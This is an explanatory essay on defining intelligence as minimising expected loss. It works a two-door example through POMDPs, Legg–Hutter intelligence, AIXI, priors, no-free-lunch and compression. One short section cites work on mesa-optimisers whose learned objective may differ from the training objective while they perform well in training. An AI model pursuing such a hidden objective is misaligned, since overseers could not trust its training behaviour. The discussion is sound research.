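Unlike the owner, who can see whether the roof leaks, the agent at the two doors cannot see where the food is. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models problems where the agent cannot see the true state. *Partial Observability* (Sutton and Barto) defines a POMDP as an MDP with a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation after each action and state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought methods for this problem from operations research into AI. In a POMDP, the agent bases its plan on its belief, which is a probability for each possible state.

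At the doors, the agent's belief is the probability b that the food is on the left. Opening the left door has an expected loss of 1 − b, and opening the right door has an expected loss of b. Reading the sign adds a loss of 0.1 and moves the belief to 0 or 1. The agent then opens the correct door with no further loss. The Bellman equation, with beliefs in place of states, gives the lowest expected loss as the smallest of b, 1 − b and 0.1.

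| Probability that food is left | Uncertainty (entropy, in nats) | Expected loss if the agent opens the likelier door | Expected loss if it reads the sign first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Read |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Read |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Open |

When the food is equally likely to be behind either door, reading the sign first reduces the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.1. The agent has no separate drive to find things out, though an observer might call it curious. It reads the sign because the message will affect which door it opens. When the agent is 95% sure which door hides the food, reading the sign would add more loss than it would be expected to prevent. The agent would accept no loss to read a sign giving tomorrow's weather, however little it knew about the weather, because the forecast would not affect its choice of door.

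Reading the sign can help even if the sign is sometimes wrong. If it is correct 80% of the time, an agent that starts at 0.5 and follows the sign has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is still better than guessing. At 60%, the expected loss is 0.5, and reading no longer helps.

However, this agent already knows how reliable the sign is. An agent that doesn't could treat the reliability as another hidden fact and plan over its beliefs about that too. This works in principle, but the number of possible beliefs grows so fast that the exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Engineers often add a bonus for exploring instead, so the curiosity of real learning systems may well come from that bonus rather than from minimising expected loss.

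### Data that depend on the agent

In reinforcement learning, the policy affects both the losses and how often each situation arises. By contrast, a program that learns to label photographs usually has a fixed set of examples. Its expected loss is its average loss over them, and a wrong label does not change which photograph comes next.

Suppose an agent always opens the left door and never reads the sign. Its records show how often the food was on the left but contain nothing about the sign. Another system could achieve the lowest possible log loss on those records by forecasting 50% each time, and still have an expected loss of 0.5 when it had to choose a door. To lower that loss, someone has to read the sign, because more records of the same kind would still contain nothing about it.

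Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Reward is enough* that a large dataset of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. A system may generalise beyond its data, but they expect this to be imperfect in a complex environment. An agent, however, can check the gaps in its knowledge that matter most at the time by acting.

A fixed dataset often also fixes the loss for each error. By contrast, Silver and colleagues point out that an animal's loss from failing to recognise a crocodile depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming, and on whether it would then fight or flee.

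### Why expected loss is linear

A policy changes expected loss only by changing the state-action distribution, which is how often the agent takes each action in each state. The discount gives successive years weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. The owner who starts with a leaking roof and always repairs it spends 60% of this weighted time repairing a leak and 40% under a sound roof. The average loss is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a total loss of 3, the same as before. An owner who always uses the bucket has an average loss of 2 and a total of 4.

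Now suppose the owner tosses a fair coin at the start to choose one of these policies for good. The distribution is then halfway between the other two, with 50% of the weighted time on the bucket, 30% on repairs and 20% under a sound roof. The average loss is 1.75 and the total is 3.5, also exactly halfway. In general,

expected loss = the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of frequency × loss.

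The losses are fixed numbers, so the expected loss is linear in the frequencies, and a mixture of two policies can't do better than the better of the two. For this reason, as Hamidi and Deacon note, an agent with a single reward always has an optimal policy that involves no chance.

In the door example, expected loss is 0.1 × the frequency of reading the sign + 1 × the frequency of opening the wrong door. Reading the sign raises the first frequency from 0 to 1 and lowers the second from 0.5 to 0, so expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The formula has no separate term for information. No fixed set of losses for the two doors can reproduce the goal of making the choice of door as varied as possible, as measured by entropy. Always going left scores 0 on that measure, as does always going right, but tossing a coin between them scores 0.693. Under fixed losses, the coin toss would score the average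 of the other two.

### The argument of "Reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues propose that we can understand intelligence, and all the abilities associated with it, as serving to maximise reward. Their hypothesis is about which abilities appear when an agent pursues a single goal, which Sutton's reward hypothesis doesn't address.

"Reward is enough" accepts that a designer can obtain almost any behaviour with a reward made for the purpose, such as a point for each grammatical sentence. It makes the stronger claim that a simple reward could produce such abilities even if nobody chose it for that purpose. In one example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may need to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help and perhaps build a company. Since many other rewards would require similar abilities,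 the paper suggests that the choice of reward may matter little.

Part of this is true by definition. If nobody can collect many pebbles without understanding tides, then an agent that collects many pebbles understands tides. But it takes evidence to show that an environment requires such abilities and that an agent can learn them. In a walled yard with ten pebbles, an agent could maximise the same reward with almost none of these abilities. The breadth of the agent's abilities comes mainly from the environment, so a low expected loss implies general intelligence only if the environment requires it.

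Silver and colleagues' best evidence about learning is AlphaZero, which received a reward of 0 until the end of each game of Go, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately. AlphaZero learned them together, discovered new opening sequences, and acquired a different set of abilities when its designers applied the same method to chess. This shows that one simple reward can produce many connected skills within a game. Silver and colleagues admit that such examples are far narrower than the natural world, and they give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They present the extension from games to general intelligence as a conjecture.

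### Is one number enough?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising reward can produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but they object to the assumption that the reward is a single number (a scalar). They argue that agents should keep a separate reward for each of several objectives.

Their mathematical argument is that maximising a weighted sum can rule out the best option, whatever the weights. Suppose an animal can choose a trip that brings 10 units of food and no water, one that brings 10 of water and no food, or one that brings 4 of each. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the trips score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. For any w, at least one of the first two trips scores 5 or more, so an animal that picks the highest score never takes the balanced trip. But the balanced trip is best for an animal that needs both food and water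 from every trip.

This rules out weighted sums but not other scalar scores. If we score each trip by whichever supply is smaller, the balanced trip scores 4 and the others score 0. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument with lexicographic goals, which no single utility function can represent.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards help an agent adapt. Suppose a marsh offers an animal 2 units of food and 8 of water, and a wood offers 7 of food and 2 of water. If food and water have equal weight, the marsh totals 10 and the wood 9, so the animal goes to the marsh. Then heavy rain makes water plentiful everywhere, and only food matters. An animal that remembers the separate amounts can switch to the wood at once, but one that remembers only the totals has to learn again. This advantage is real, but it concerns how an agent learns and stores information. An agent with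 a single long-run reward would also benefit from keeping separate records if such changes were common. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent might develop this ability by itself, as animals did through evolution, but think it more practical to build it in.

Their evidence from biology is open to a similar reply. Hunger and thirst have separate signals, and the brain values food more when an animal is hungry. But Hamidi and Deacon, who criticise the reward hypothesis, grant that a fixed rule can combine several drives into one number, and that changing weights can be included in the state. "Hungry, with food nearby" would then be a different state from "full, with food nearby".

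Vamplew and colleagues add that an AI system pursuing a single reward without limit could be dangerous. That danger is a reason not to build such a system, but the system could still be intelligent.

### Being trained by a loss and aiming at it

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the training algorithm lets a neural network act, measures the return, and adjusts the network to make the actions that preceded a better return more likely. The reward determines the adjustment, but the network does not need to represent the reward or plan to get it. Neither side in this debate therefore has to assume that an agent wants its reward.

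Suppose a lamp is always lit above the door with the food during training. Training might produce an agent that looks for food and uses the lamp as a clue, or an agent that goes to lit lamps. Both always find the food, so their training losses are identical. If someone then leaves both doors ajar and lights the lamp above the door without food, the first agent can look inside and go to the food, while the second goes to the lamp.

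In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes an agent's thinking during training, and that we should not assume the trained agent will value reward itself. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had examined a related case in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), in which the trained system is itself an optimiser that searches for ways to achieve some objective. They called such a system a mesa-optimiser and warned that its objective may differ from the one used to train it, even if the system performs well throughout training.

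Evolution is an example of the same gap. Vamplew and colleagues describe it as selecting for reproduction and producing animals that seek food, drink, sex and company. An animal need not store reproduction as a goal in its brain.

A trained system may still aim at its reward. For example, a planner aims at low expected loss if it calculates the expected loss of each action at the doors and takes the action with the lowest. But low loss in training does not show that a system works this way.

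This makes the phrase "a process that minimises expected loss" in the proposed definition ambiguous. It could refer to the training procedure or the system it produces. Chen notes that many current AI agents stop adjusting after training and repeat the behaviour they learned. Such a system may have a low expected loss without minimising anything, just as the agent that goes to lit lamps did well in training without seeking food.

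### Learning without an end point

Abel and colleagues (2024) criticise three dogmas of reinforcement learning, including the reward hypothesis and a focus on environments at the expense of agents. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. A particular learning algorithm is only one example of how an agent could work, so it does not fill this gap.

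The remaining dogma, which matters most here, is treating learning as the search for a solution. Every MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so researchers tend to design agents that approach such a policy and can then stop learning. For example, an agent that plays a huge number of games of backgammon is supposed to eventually play optimally. Abel and colleagues would rather study learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving indefinitely. They admit that this leaves basic questions open, such as how to evaluate an agent when there is no optimal solution to compare it with.

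If adaptation is essential to intelligence, an agent that has solved its task and stopped learning seems to lack something, even though its expected loss is as low as possible. A defender of expected loss can answer by enlarging the task. Suppose the agent returns to the doors every day, and each night there is a 20% chance that the food moves to the other side. The agent knows which door had the food yesterday, but opening that door today has an expected loss of 0.2. Reading the sign adds a loss of only 0.1, so the best policy is to read it every day. If the chance of a move were 5%, it would be better to open yesterday's door without reading the sign. The agent follows the same policy each day, but its beliefs and actions keep adapting.

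Silver and colleagues similarly argue that a long-lived agent in a rich environment will meet more situations than its designers could prepare it for, so it must constantly adapt to achieve a high reward. On this view, the dogma is a fault in the tasks researchers choose, and they can drop it without giving up the aim of minimising expected loss.

Hamidi and Deacon raise a more basic objection, which is that Abel and colleagues never define adaptation. In their response, which first appeared in July 2025, they propose a definition based on evolution. They argue that adaptation combines the improvement of existing solutions with an open-ended search for new ones. Species move into new niches to escape competition, and they change their environments, which then change them. Organisms often need only be good enough to survive, so many different ways of living can persist. Hamidi and Deacon cite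 theories that similar processes of variation and selection take place in the brain during a single lifetime, although these remain hypotheses.

A survival test can be written as a loss of 0 for an organism that survives and 1 for one that does not. All the ways of living that guarantee survival then have the same loss, so minimising it gives no reason to look for another. Variety may still be useful in case the environment changes, just as the sign is useful when the food may have moved. But to calculate how useful it is, the agent needs probabilities for the possible changes. Hamidi and Deacon's objection is about changes that nobody has thought of, which are not in the list of states and so have no probability. The agent at the doors can prepare for the food to change sides because its model includes that possibility, but it would have no reason to look behind a third door that someone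 built overnight.

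## Over which situations should the loss be averaged?

If the agent at the doors considered more possibilities, it would have a reason to look behind a third door, but it would need a probability for each possibility. An examiner comparing agents has the same problem, because a low loss in one environment shows little. Even the device that can only turn left does perfectly in a building where every correct turn is a left. To compare agents in general, the examiner has to choose a range of environments and decide how much each one counts.

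Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* gives the best-known answer. It averages over every environment that a computer could simulate and gives the simpler ones more weight.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

In this framework, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Both may depend on the whole history, so the rewards need not be Markov.

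Legg and Hutter required that the total reward in any environment not exceed 1. They preferred this rule to a fixed discount, which would limit how far ahead an agent plans. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent hardly looks beyond 20 steps, and whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. If we define the loss in an environment as 1 minus the total reward, the loss also lies between 0 and 1.

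Each environment also has to be computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of every observation and reward. Environments can still involve chance, since a program can calculate that a coin toss has a 50% chance of heads even though it can't predict the result. If environments didn't have to be computable, most would be infinitely complex and have little structure for an agent to learn.

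There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

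Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. An environment of complexity K has a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. An agent's score is then

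universal intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × the agent's expected total reward.

Complexity is different from difficulty. An elaborate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy, and it adds the same amount to every agent's score.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the need for an average with a game in which a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. The player gets each note by saying "yes", and an intelligent player soon says "yes" every time. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" in the 13th round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" in that round and survive. That player does better in this environment but worse in most environments that start the same way.

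The measure gives a low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that records which actions have led to reward after each observation. This learner repeats the best action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

### How the weights change the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, and agents A and B earn the following expected rewards.

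| Agent | First environment | Second environment | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With weights of 1/2 and 1/4, which correspond to complexities of 1 and 2 bits, A is more intelligent. If we swap the weights, B is more intelligent, although neither agent's behaviour has changed.

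A change of reference machine can swap the weights in this way. For example, a machine with the rules of chess built in needs only a short program to simulate a chess game, so chess gets more weight and Deep Blue's score rises. This effect is limited because any reference machine can run another's programs through a translator, so an environment's complexity changes by at most the translator's length. But a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about 1,000, and the reversal in the table needs only a factor of 2.

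Legg and Hutter acknowledged that agents' relative intelligence can depend on the reference machine. They expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but did not prove this. They also knew of no elegant way to single out one machine.

### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

The weights come from a theory of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. His prior gives each computable hypothesis a probability that halves with each extra bit of complexity. A predictor then averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses that still fit the data.

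Suppose there are three hypotheses about which of the two doors has the food: it is always on the left (weight 1/2), it alternates, starting on the left (weight 1/4), or it is on the left for two days and on the right from then on (weight 1/8). On the first day the food is on the left, which fits all three, so the predictor gives "left" a probability of (1/2 + 1/8) ÷ (7/8), or about 0.71, for the second day. If the food is on the right that day, only the alternating hypothesis still fits, and the predictor makes no more mistakes as long as that hypothesis is true.

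The predictor's surprise is about 1.25 nats on the second day and 0 on every other day. In general, its total surprise exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the true hypothesis from the start by at most 0.693 nats per bit of that hypothesis's complexity. The alternating hypothesis has 2 bits of complexity, so the limit is 1.39 nats, however many days the predictor forecasts. Switching to a reference machine that adds 10 bits to the hypothesis's complexity raises this limit by 6.93 nats in total, which matters very little over a million forecasts.

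Hutter combined this prior with reinforcement learning in 2000 to define an ideal agent called AIXI. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2015) describes AIXI as the Bayes-optimal agent with Solomonoff's prior. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and updates their probabilities after each observation. It considers every future that might follow each action and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Like the agent that reads the sign, AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful.

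AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. This follows almost directly from the definition, because AIXI chooses its actions to maximise the average that the score measures. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment.

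Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. To be sure that a program is the shortest that produces a given result, we would have to know whether each shorter program eventually stops with that result or runs for ever. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this.

Some quantities that no program can calculate are still limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not even limit computable. But they constructed a limit-computable agent whose expected reward is within a chosen small amount of the maximum. AIXI is harder to compute because it must always find the best action, even when two actions are almost equally good. Genewein and colleagues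 note that known algorithms can approximate AIXI increasingly well as computing power grows, though a brute-force approach needs very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

AIXI's list of hypotheses also excludes any world that contains AIXI, because the list covers only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and may meet others like themselves.

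### When the prior stops an agent from learning

A predictor recovers from a bad prior because it receives new data regardless of what it forecasts, but an agent may never recover because its prior affects which data it collects.

Suppose an agent gets 30% of the maximum future reward if it always opens the left door. It assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that opening the right door even once would end all reward, and 1% to the hypothesis that it would bring the maximum reward. The expected reward for opening the right door is 1% of the maximum, so the agent opens the left door every day. Both hypotheses predict the same results for the left door, so the agent never learns which one is true. It would try the right door only if the expected reward from the left fell below 1%.

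*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a version of Solomonoff's prior called a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, some choice of reference machine makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected future reward does not fall too close to zero. Another choice, the Gödel prior, stops a computable relative of AIXI from acting at all.

The same trick works on the measure of intelligence. If nearly all the weight is on environments that punish any agent for opening the right door, a device that can only open the left door scores almost as high as AIXI. Leike and Hutter concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective. Their reference machines may be contrived, but there is no agreed definition of a more "natural" one. Without such a definition, Legg–Hutter intelligence is a family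 of measures that can differ on which agents are intelligent.

Researchers have looked for a standard that does not depend on the prior. One candidate is Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent is uniformly better in Wald's sense. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other agent when the list includes all computable environments, because for any behaviour there is an environment that rewards only that behaviour.

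Another candidate is eventual success. Legg and Hutter cite a theorem that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. But the theorem requires one agent that eventually does well in every environment on the list. No such agent exists for the full list, which includes one environment where opening the left door ends all reward and another where opening the right door does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that researchers conjectured AIXI would still converge to optimal behaviour in any computable environment, but that counterexamples using bad priors disproved this.

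Extra exploration can help. Under Thompson sampling, for example, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The agent in the example would then eventually try the right door. Leike and Hutter (2017) describe weak asymptotic optimality as the only known nontrivial objective standard for general reinforcement learners. An agent meets it if the gap between its expected reward and the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero on average over time.

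This standard can conflict with the Legg–Hutter score. No agent scores higher than AIXI under the same weights, so exploration that AIXI would avoid cannot raise an agent's score and may lower it. The standard also compares an agent's performance only with the best it could still achieve, so an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap counts as optimal.

### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation. The theorems show, roughly, that all search methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. This seems to rule out general intelligence.

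With the two doors, the food can be on the left both days, on the right both days, or switch sides in either direction between the first day and the second. Suppose three agents open the left door on the first day. On the second day, a learner opens the door that had the food, a contrarian opens the other door, and a stubborn agent opens the left door again. Opening a wrong door adds 1 to an agent's loss.

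| Food on days 1 and 2 | Learner | Contrarian | Stubborn agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left, right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, left | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average with equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average if the food stays put 80% of the time | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1 |

With equal weights, the food's location on the first day doesn't help predict its location on the second, so learning is useless. If the food stays on the same side 80% of the time, and both sides are equally likely on the first day, the learner does best. Legg and Hutter similarly reply that the standard versions of the theorems assume equal weights, while their own measure gives more weight to simple environments.

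Their reply is correct, but it makes the choice of weights even more important. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also describes an indifference prior, which mixes environments with copies in which the labels of the agent's actions are swapped. For every environment where the left door is better, there is an equally likely one where the right door is better. Under this prior, all policies are equally good if the agent cares only about a limited number of steps, as they are under equal weights. Hibbard (2008) adapted the Legg–Hutter measure to finite state machines, simple computers with a fixed number of internal states, and proved a no-free-lunch result for that version. He also showed that the original measure is unbiased only if the reference machine is constrained.

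The theorems imply that no agent does better than another on average when all possible environments are weighted equally. General intelligence is still possible, but any claim that an agent has it depends on giving some environments more weight than others.

### The case against Occam's razor

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to define intelligence by performance in a wide range of environments, but reject their appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to exist. Physics, biology and society contain both simple and complex things. They also cite a recent justification of Occam's razor in machine learning, in which simplicity is a means of learning well and the truth need not be simple.

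The charge of vagueness is weaker against Legg and Hutter than against informal uses of the razor, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. However, it is still vague which machine to choose. Dominitz and Manski's other objection is more serious, because the mathematics of complexity cannot justify giving simple environments more weight.

Dominitz and Manski instead suggest that intelligence may be a general ability to specify a realistic list of possible states of the world. A decision maker can make the list too short by being certain about things they do not know, or too long by ignoring credible information.

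Dominitz and Manski's example is an election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. If we assume nothing about everyone else, his support could be anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. Pollsters usually assume that non-respondents resemble respondents with similar characteristics. In its simplest form, this assumption gives exactly 54.4%. Dominitz and Manski do not find it credible, and a larger poll with the same response rate would not make it more credible. They prefer a weaker assumption that limits how much support for Trump can differ between respondents and non-respondents. If it differed by at most 10 percentage points, his overall support would be between about 44.5% and 64.3%.

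This is good advice for a pollster, but it does not provide a measure of intelligence. Dominitz and Manski admit that "realistic" and "credible" are vague, so an examiner using a definition that relies on them would still have to judge whose list is realistic before comparing two agents.

### Worst cases and regret

An examiner can also do without weights by comparing worst cases, as a minimax decision maker does. Dominitz and Manski favour minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951 because he found Wald's minimax rule too pessimistic. Regret, called relative loss in the MIT lecture notes, is how much more an action loses than the best one available in the same state. The rule is to choose the action whose largest regret, over all states, is smallest.

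Suppose an animal can stay in its burrow, for a loss of 5 in any weather, or forage, for a loss of 6 in a drought and 0 otherwise. Staying has the smaller worst-case loss, 5 compared with 6. But an animal that stays when there is no drought loses 5 more than it would have by foraging, while one that forages in a drought loses only 1 more than it would have by staying. Minimax regret, which minimises the largest such difference, therefore favours foraging. Expected loss favours foraging only if the probability of a drought is below 5/6.

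Regret depends on which other actions are available. If the animal could also migrate, with a loss of 0 in a drought and 8 otherwise, the best possible loss in a drought would fall from 5 to 0. The largest regrets would then be 5 for staying, 6 for foraging and 8 for migrating, so the animal would stay under the rule. Adding the option to migrate changes the decision even though the animal does not migrate.

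Neither rule can rank agents over all computable environments. Every agent has the same worst case, because some environments never give any reward. Every agent's largest regret is also as large as possible, or arbitrarily close to it, because for any agent there is an environment that gives the full reward for one long sequence of actions the agent is extremely unlikely to take, and nothing for any other. The rules are useful only with a shorter list of environments, which explains why Dominitz and Manski attach so much importance to choosing that list well.

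### Losses without a common unit

Even if everyone agreed on the environments and their weights, losses on different tasks might not be comparable. Suppose agent C makes 2 errors in a memory test and takes 30 minutes to finish a maze, while agent D makes 6 errors and takes 20 minutes. If we add errors and minutes, C has a loss of 32 and D a loss of 26. If we measure time in hours instead, C has a loss of 2.5 and D a loss of about 6.3, so the ranking reverses.

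Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in each environment to between 0 and 1, so no environment can dominate the score without bound. But the limit does not determine how much reward a given success earns, so rewards from different environments are not necessarily comparable. If one environment gives a reward of 1 for getting through a maze and another gives 0.01 for the same thing, success in the second adds a hundredth as much to the score before weighting.

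The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an alternative in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. His measure uses the probability that an outcome chosen at random would be at least as good as the one a system achieved. The score in bits is the base-two logarithm of 1 divided by that probability. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a one-in-a-million result, which scores 19.9 bits. Only the order of outcomes matters, so the score is the same whether we measure time in the maze in minutes or hours.

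However, the probability depends on what counts as random. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the phrase "a million random tries" is not fully rigorous. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* specifies a default distribution, which may describe what would happen if the agent did nothing. These baselines can give different results. Suppose someone wants a three-digit combination lock to be open and finds that it already is. This outcome scores about 10 bits compared with trying a random combination, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening the lock, but 0 bits compared with what would have happened anyway. Counting outcomes also rewards luck, because a lottery winner gets a high score for that attempt.

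Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, avoids the problem of luck by comparing policies instead of outcomes. Her measure of goal-directed intelligence is based on the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have at least as high an expected utility as the agent's policy. The lower this probability, the more intelligent the agent is in pursuing that goal.

In the two-door example, following the sign has an expected loss of 0.1, opening either door at once has 0.5, ignoring the sign has 0.6 and contradicting it has 1.1. If we draw one of the six policies with equal probability, the chance that it does at least as well as following the sign is 1/6, so following the sign is worth log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Three of the six do at least as well as opening the left door at once, so that policy is worth 1 bit. Contradicting the sign is worth 0 bits because all six do at least as well.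 Kosoy gives simpler policies a higher probability, so her figures would differ, but the principle is the same.

Multiplying every loss by 100 would not change these figures, which solves the problem of units within a task. But the figures don't reflect how much an improvement matters. If reading the sign added a loss of 0.49 instead of 0.1, following it would be only 0.01 better than guessing and would still be worth 2.6 bits. Kosoy's measure also needs two sets of probabilities, one for environments and one for policies. An examiner with a number of bits for each task still has to decide how much each task counts.

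### The score as a guide

Few people use the Legg–Hutter score as a practical measurement. *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report from Google DeepMind whose authors include Legg and Hutter, says that it does not use the score literally. It takes from the score the idea of a continuous scale with AIXI at the top, but defines its two thresholds by comparison with people. Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly matching a median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means exceeding large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest.

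Genewein and colleagues accept that performance averaged over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. A specialised system can do better than AIXI on particular tests, and they expect AIXI to overtake it only once the tests are broad enough. They consider limiting the measure to tasks that interest people now or in the future. A strict limit would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI, so one could give such tasks more weight without excluding the rest.

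One way to give more weight to the environments that matter is to choose a reference machine on which they have short programs. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant, but that it may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. The weights would then depend partly on what people had chosen to record.

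## Is accurate prediction enough for intelligence?

Genewein and colleagues would use a predictor trained on human records to decide which environments matter. Some researchers go further and claim that a good enough predictor would itself be intelligent. *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025) cites Henaff and colleagues, who call the ability to predict "the essence of intelligence". If that is right, the loss in the proposed definition could be log loss.

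### Why log loss rewards honest forecasts

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that the food is behind the left door. Reporting anything other than 0.7 raises her expected log loss by the KL divergence between her belief and the report, so she gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. Reporting 0.9, for example, would raise her expected loss from 0.611 to 0.765 nats.

Some other losses encourage exaggeration. One example is the distance between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the food is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. A forecaster who gives the left a probability of 0.7 expects a loss of 0.7 − 0.4 × her report, which is lowest if she claims to be certain. Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if an honest report always minimises its expected value. Log loss and squared distance are both proper, but log loss has the further advantage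 that the surprise of a long sequence is the sum of the surprises of its parts, because their probabilities multiply.

### Forecasting as compression

The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that good predictions make short codes possible. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) states that if a model assigns probability P to a message, the best code for that model encodes it in −log₂ P bits.

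For example, a weather station reports sun half of the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each. It can send 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow, which takes 1.75 bits a day on average. A code designed for four equally likely reports would use two bits for each. The extra 0.25 bits a day is the KL divergence again, measured in bits instead of nats.

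Arithmetic coding gets close to the ideal efficiency for any set of probabilities by encoding a whole message as one number. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes how this method turns any predictor of sequences into a compressor. One can also turn a compressor into a predictor by giving higher probabilities to whatever it encodes in fewer bits. Achieving low log loss is therefore equivalent to compressing well.

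Compression can also penalise memorising if we count the length of the program along with the compressed text. Suppose a text is 1,000,000 bits long. A program of 100,000 bits predicts it well enough to shorten it to 300,000 bits, for a total of 400,000. Another program stores the whole text and predicts every character with certainty, but is itself more than 1,000,000 bits long. The second program has the lower log loss, but the first has the smaller total. This helps with the earlier problem of a system that looks up its answers in a stored table, since a table that covers many situations is usually much longer than a method for working out the answers.

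### Evidence from language models

Almost any knowledge can help predict something. To predict what follows "37 × 48 =" in a reliable textbook, a system has to multiply the numbers or have seen the answer before. Human writing contains proofs, plans and arguments, so predicting it perfectly would require much of what the writers knew.

Average log loss gives little weight to difficult cases that are rare. If one word in 10,000 completes a calculation, and learning arithmetic saves 10 bits on each of those words, the average falls by only 0.001 bits per word. Better spelling that saves 0.01 bits on every word lowers the average by ten times as much. A system can therefore predict text well on average and still be bad at arithmetic.

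Researchers proposed compression as a test of intelligence long before modern language models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) mentions Mahoney's text-compression tests of 1999 and a prize for compressing Wikipedia that Hutter launched in 2006. *Language Modeling Is Compression* later found that large language models could compete with standard compressors on images and sound as well as text, although nobody had trained them on images or sound. Some of what they learned from text was evidently useful for other kinds of data.

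*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that language models' benchmark scores rise roughly linearly with how well they compress text. Its measure of compression left out the length of the models themselves, so it did not penalise memorising in the way described above.

Comparing language models by bits per token can mislead, because they divide text into tokens (words or parts of words) of different lengths. A model that needs 2 bits per token, with 4 characters per token, uses 0.5 bits per character. A model that needs 1.5 bits per token, with 2 characters per token, uses 0.75 bits per character, so it compresses less well. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) uses bits per character for this reason when it re-examines the linear relationship for programming tasks in several languages.

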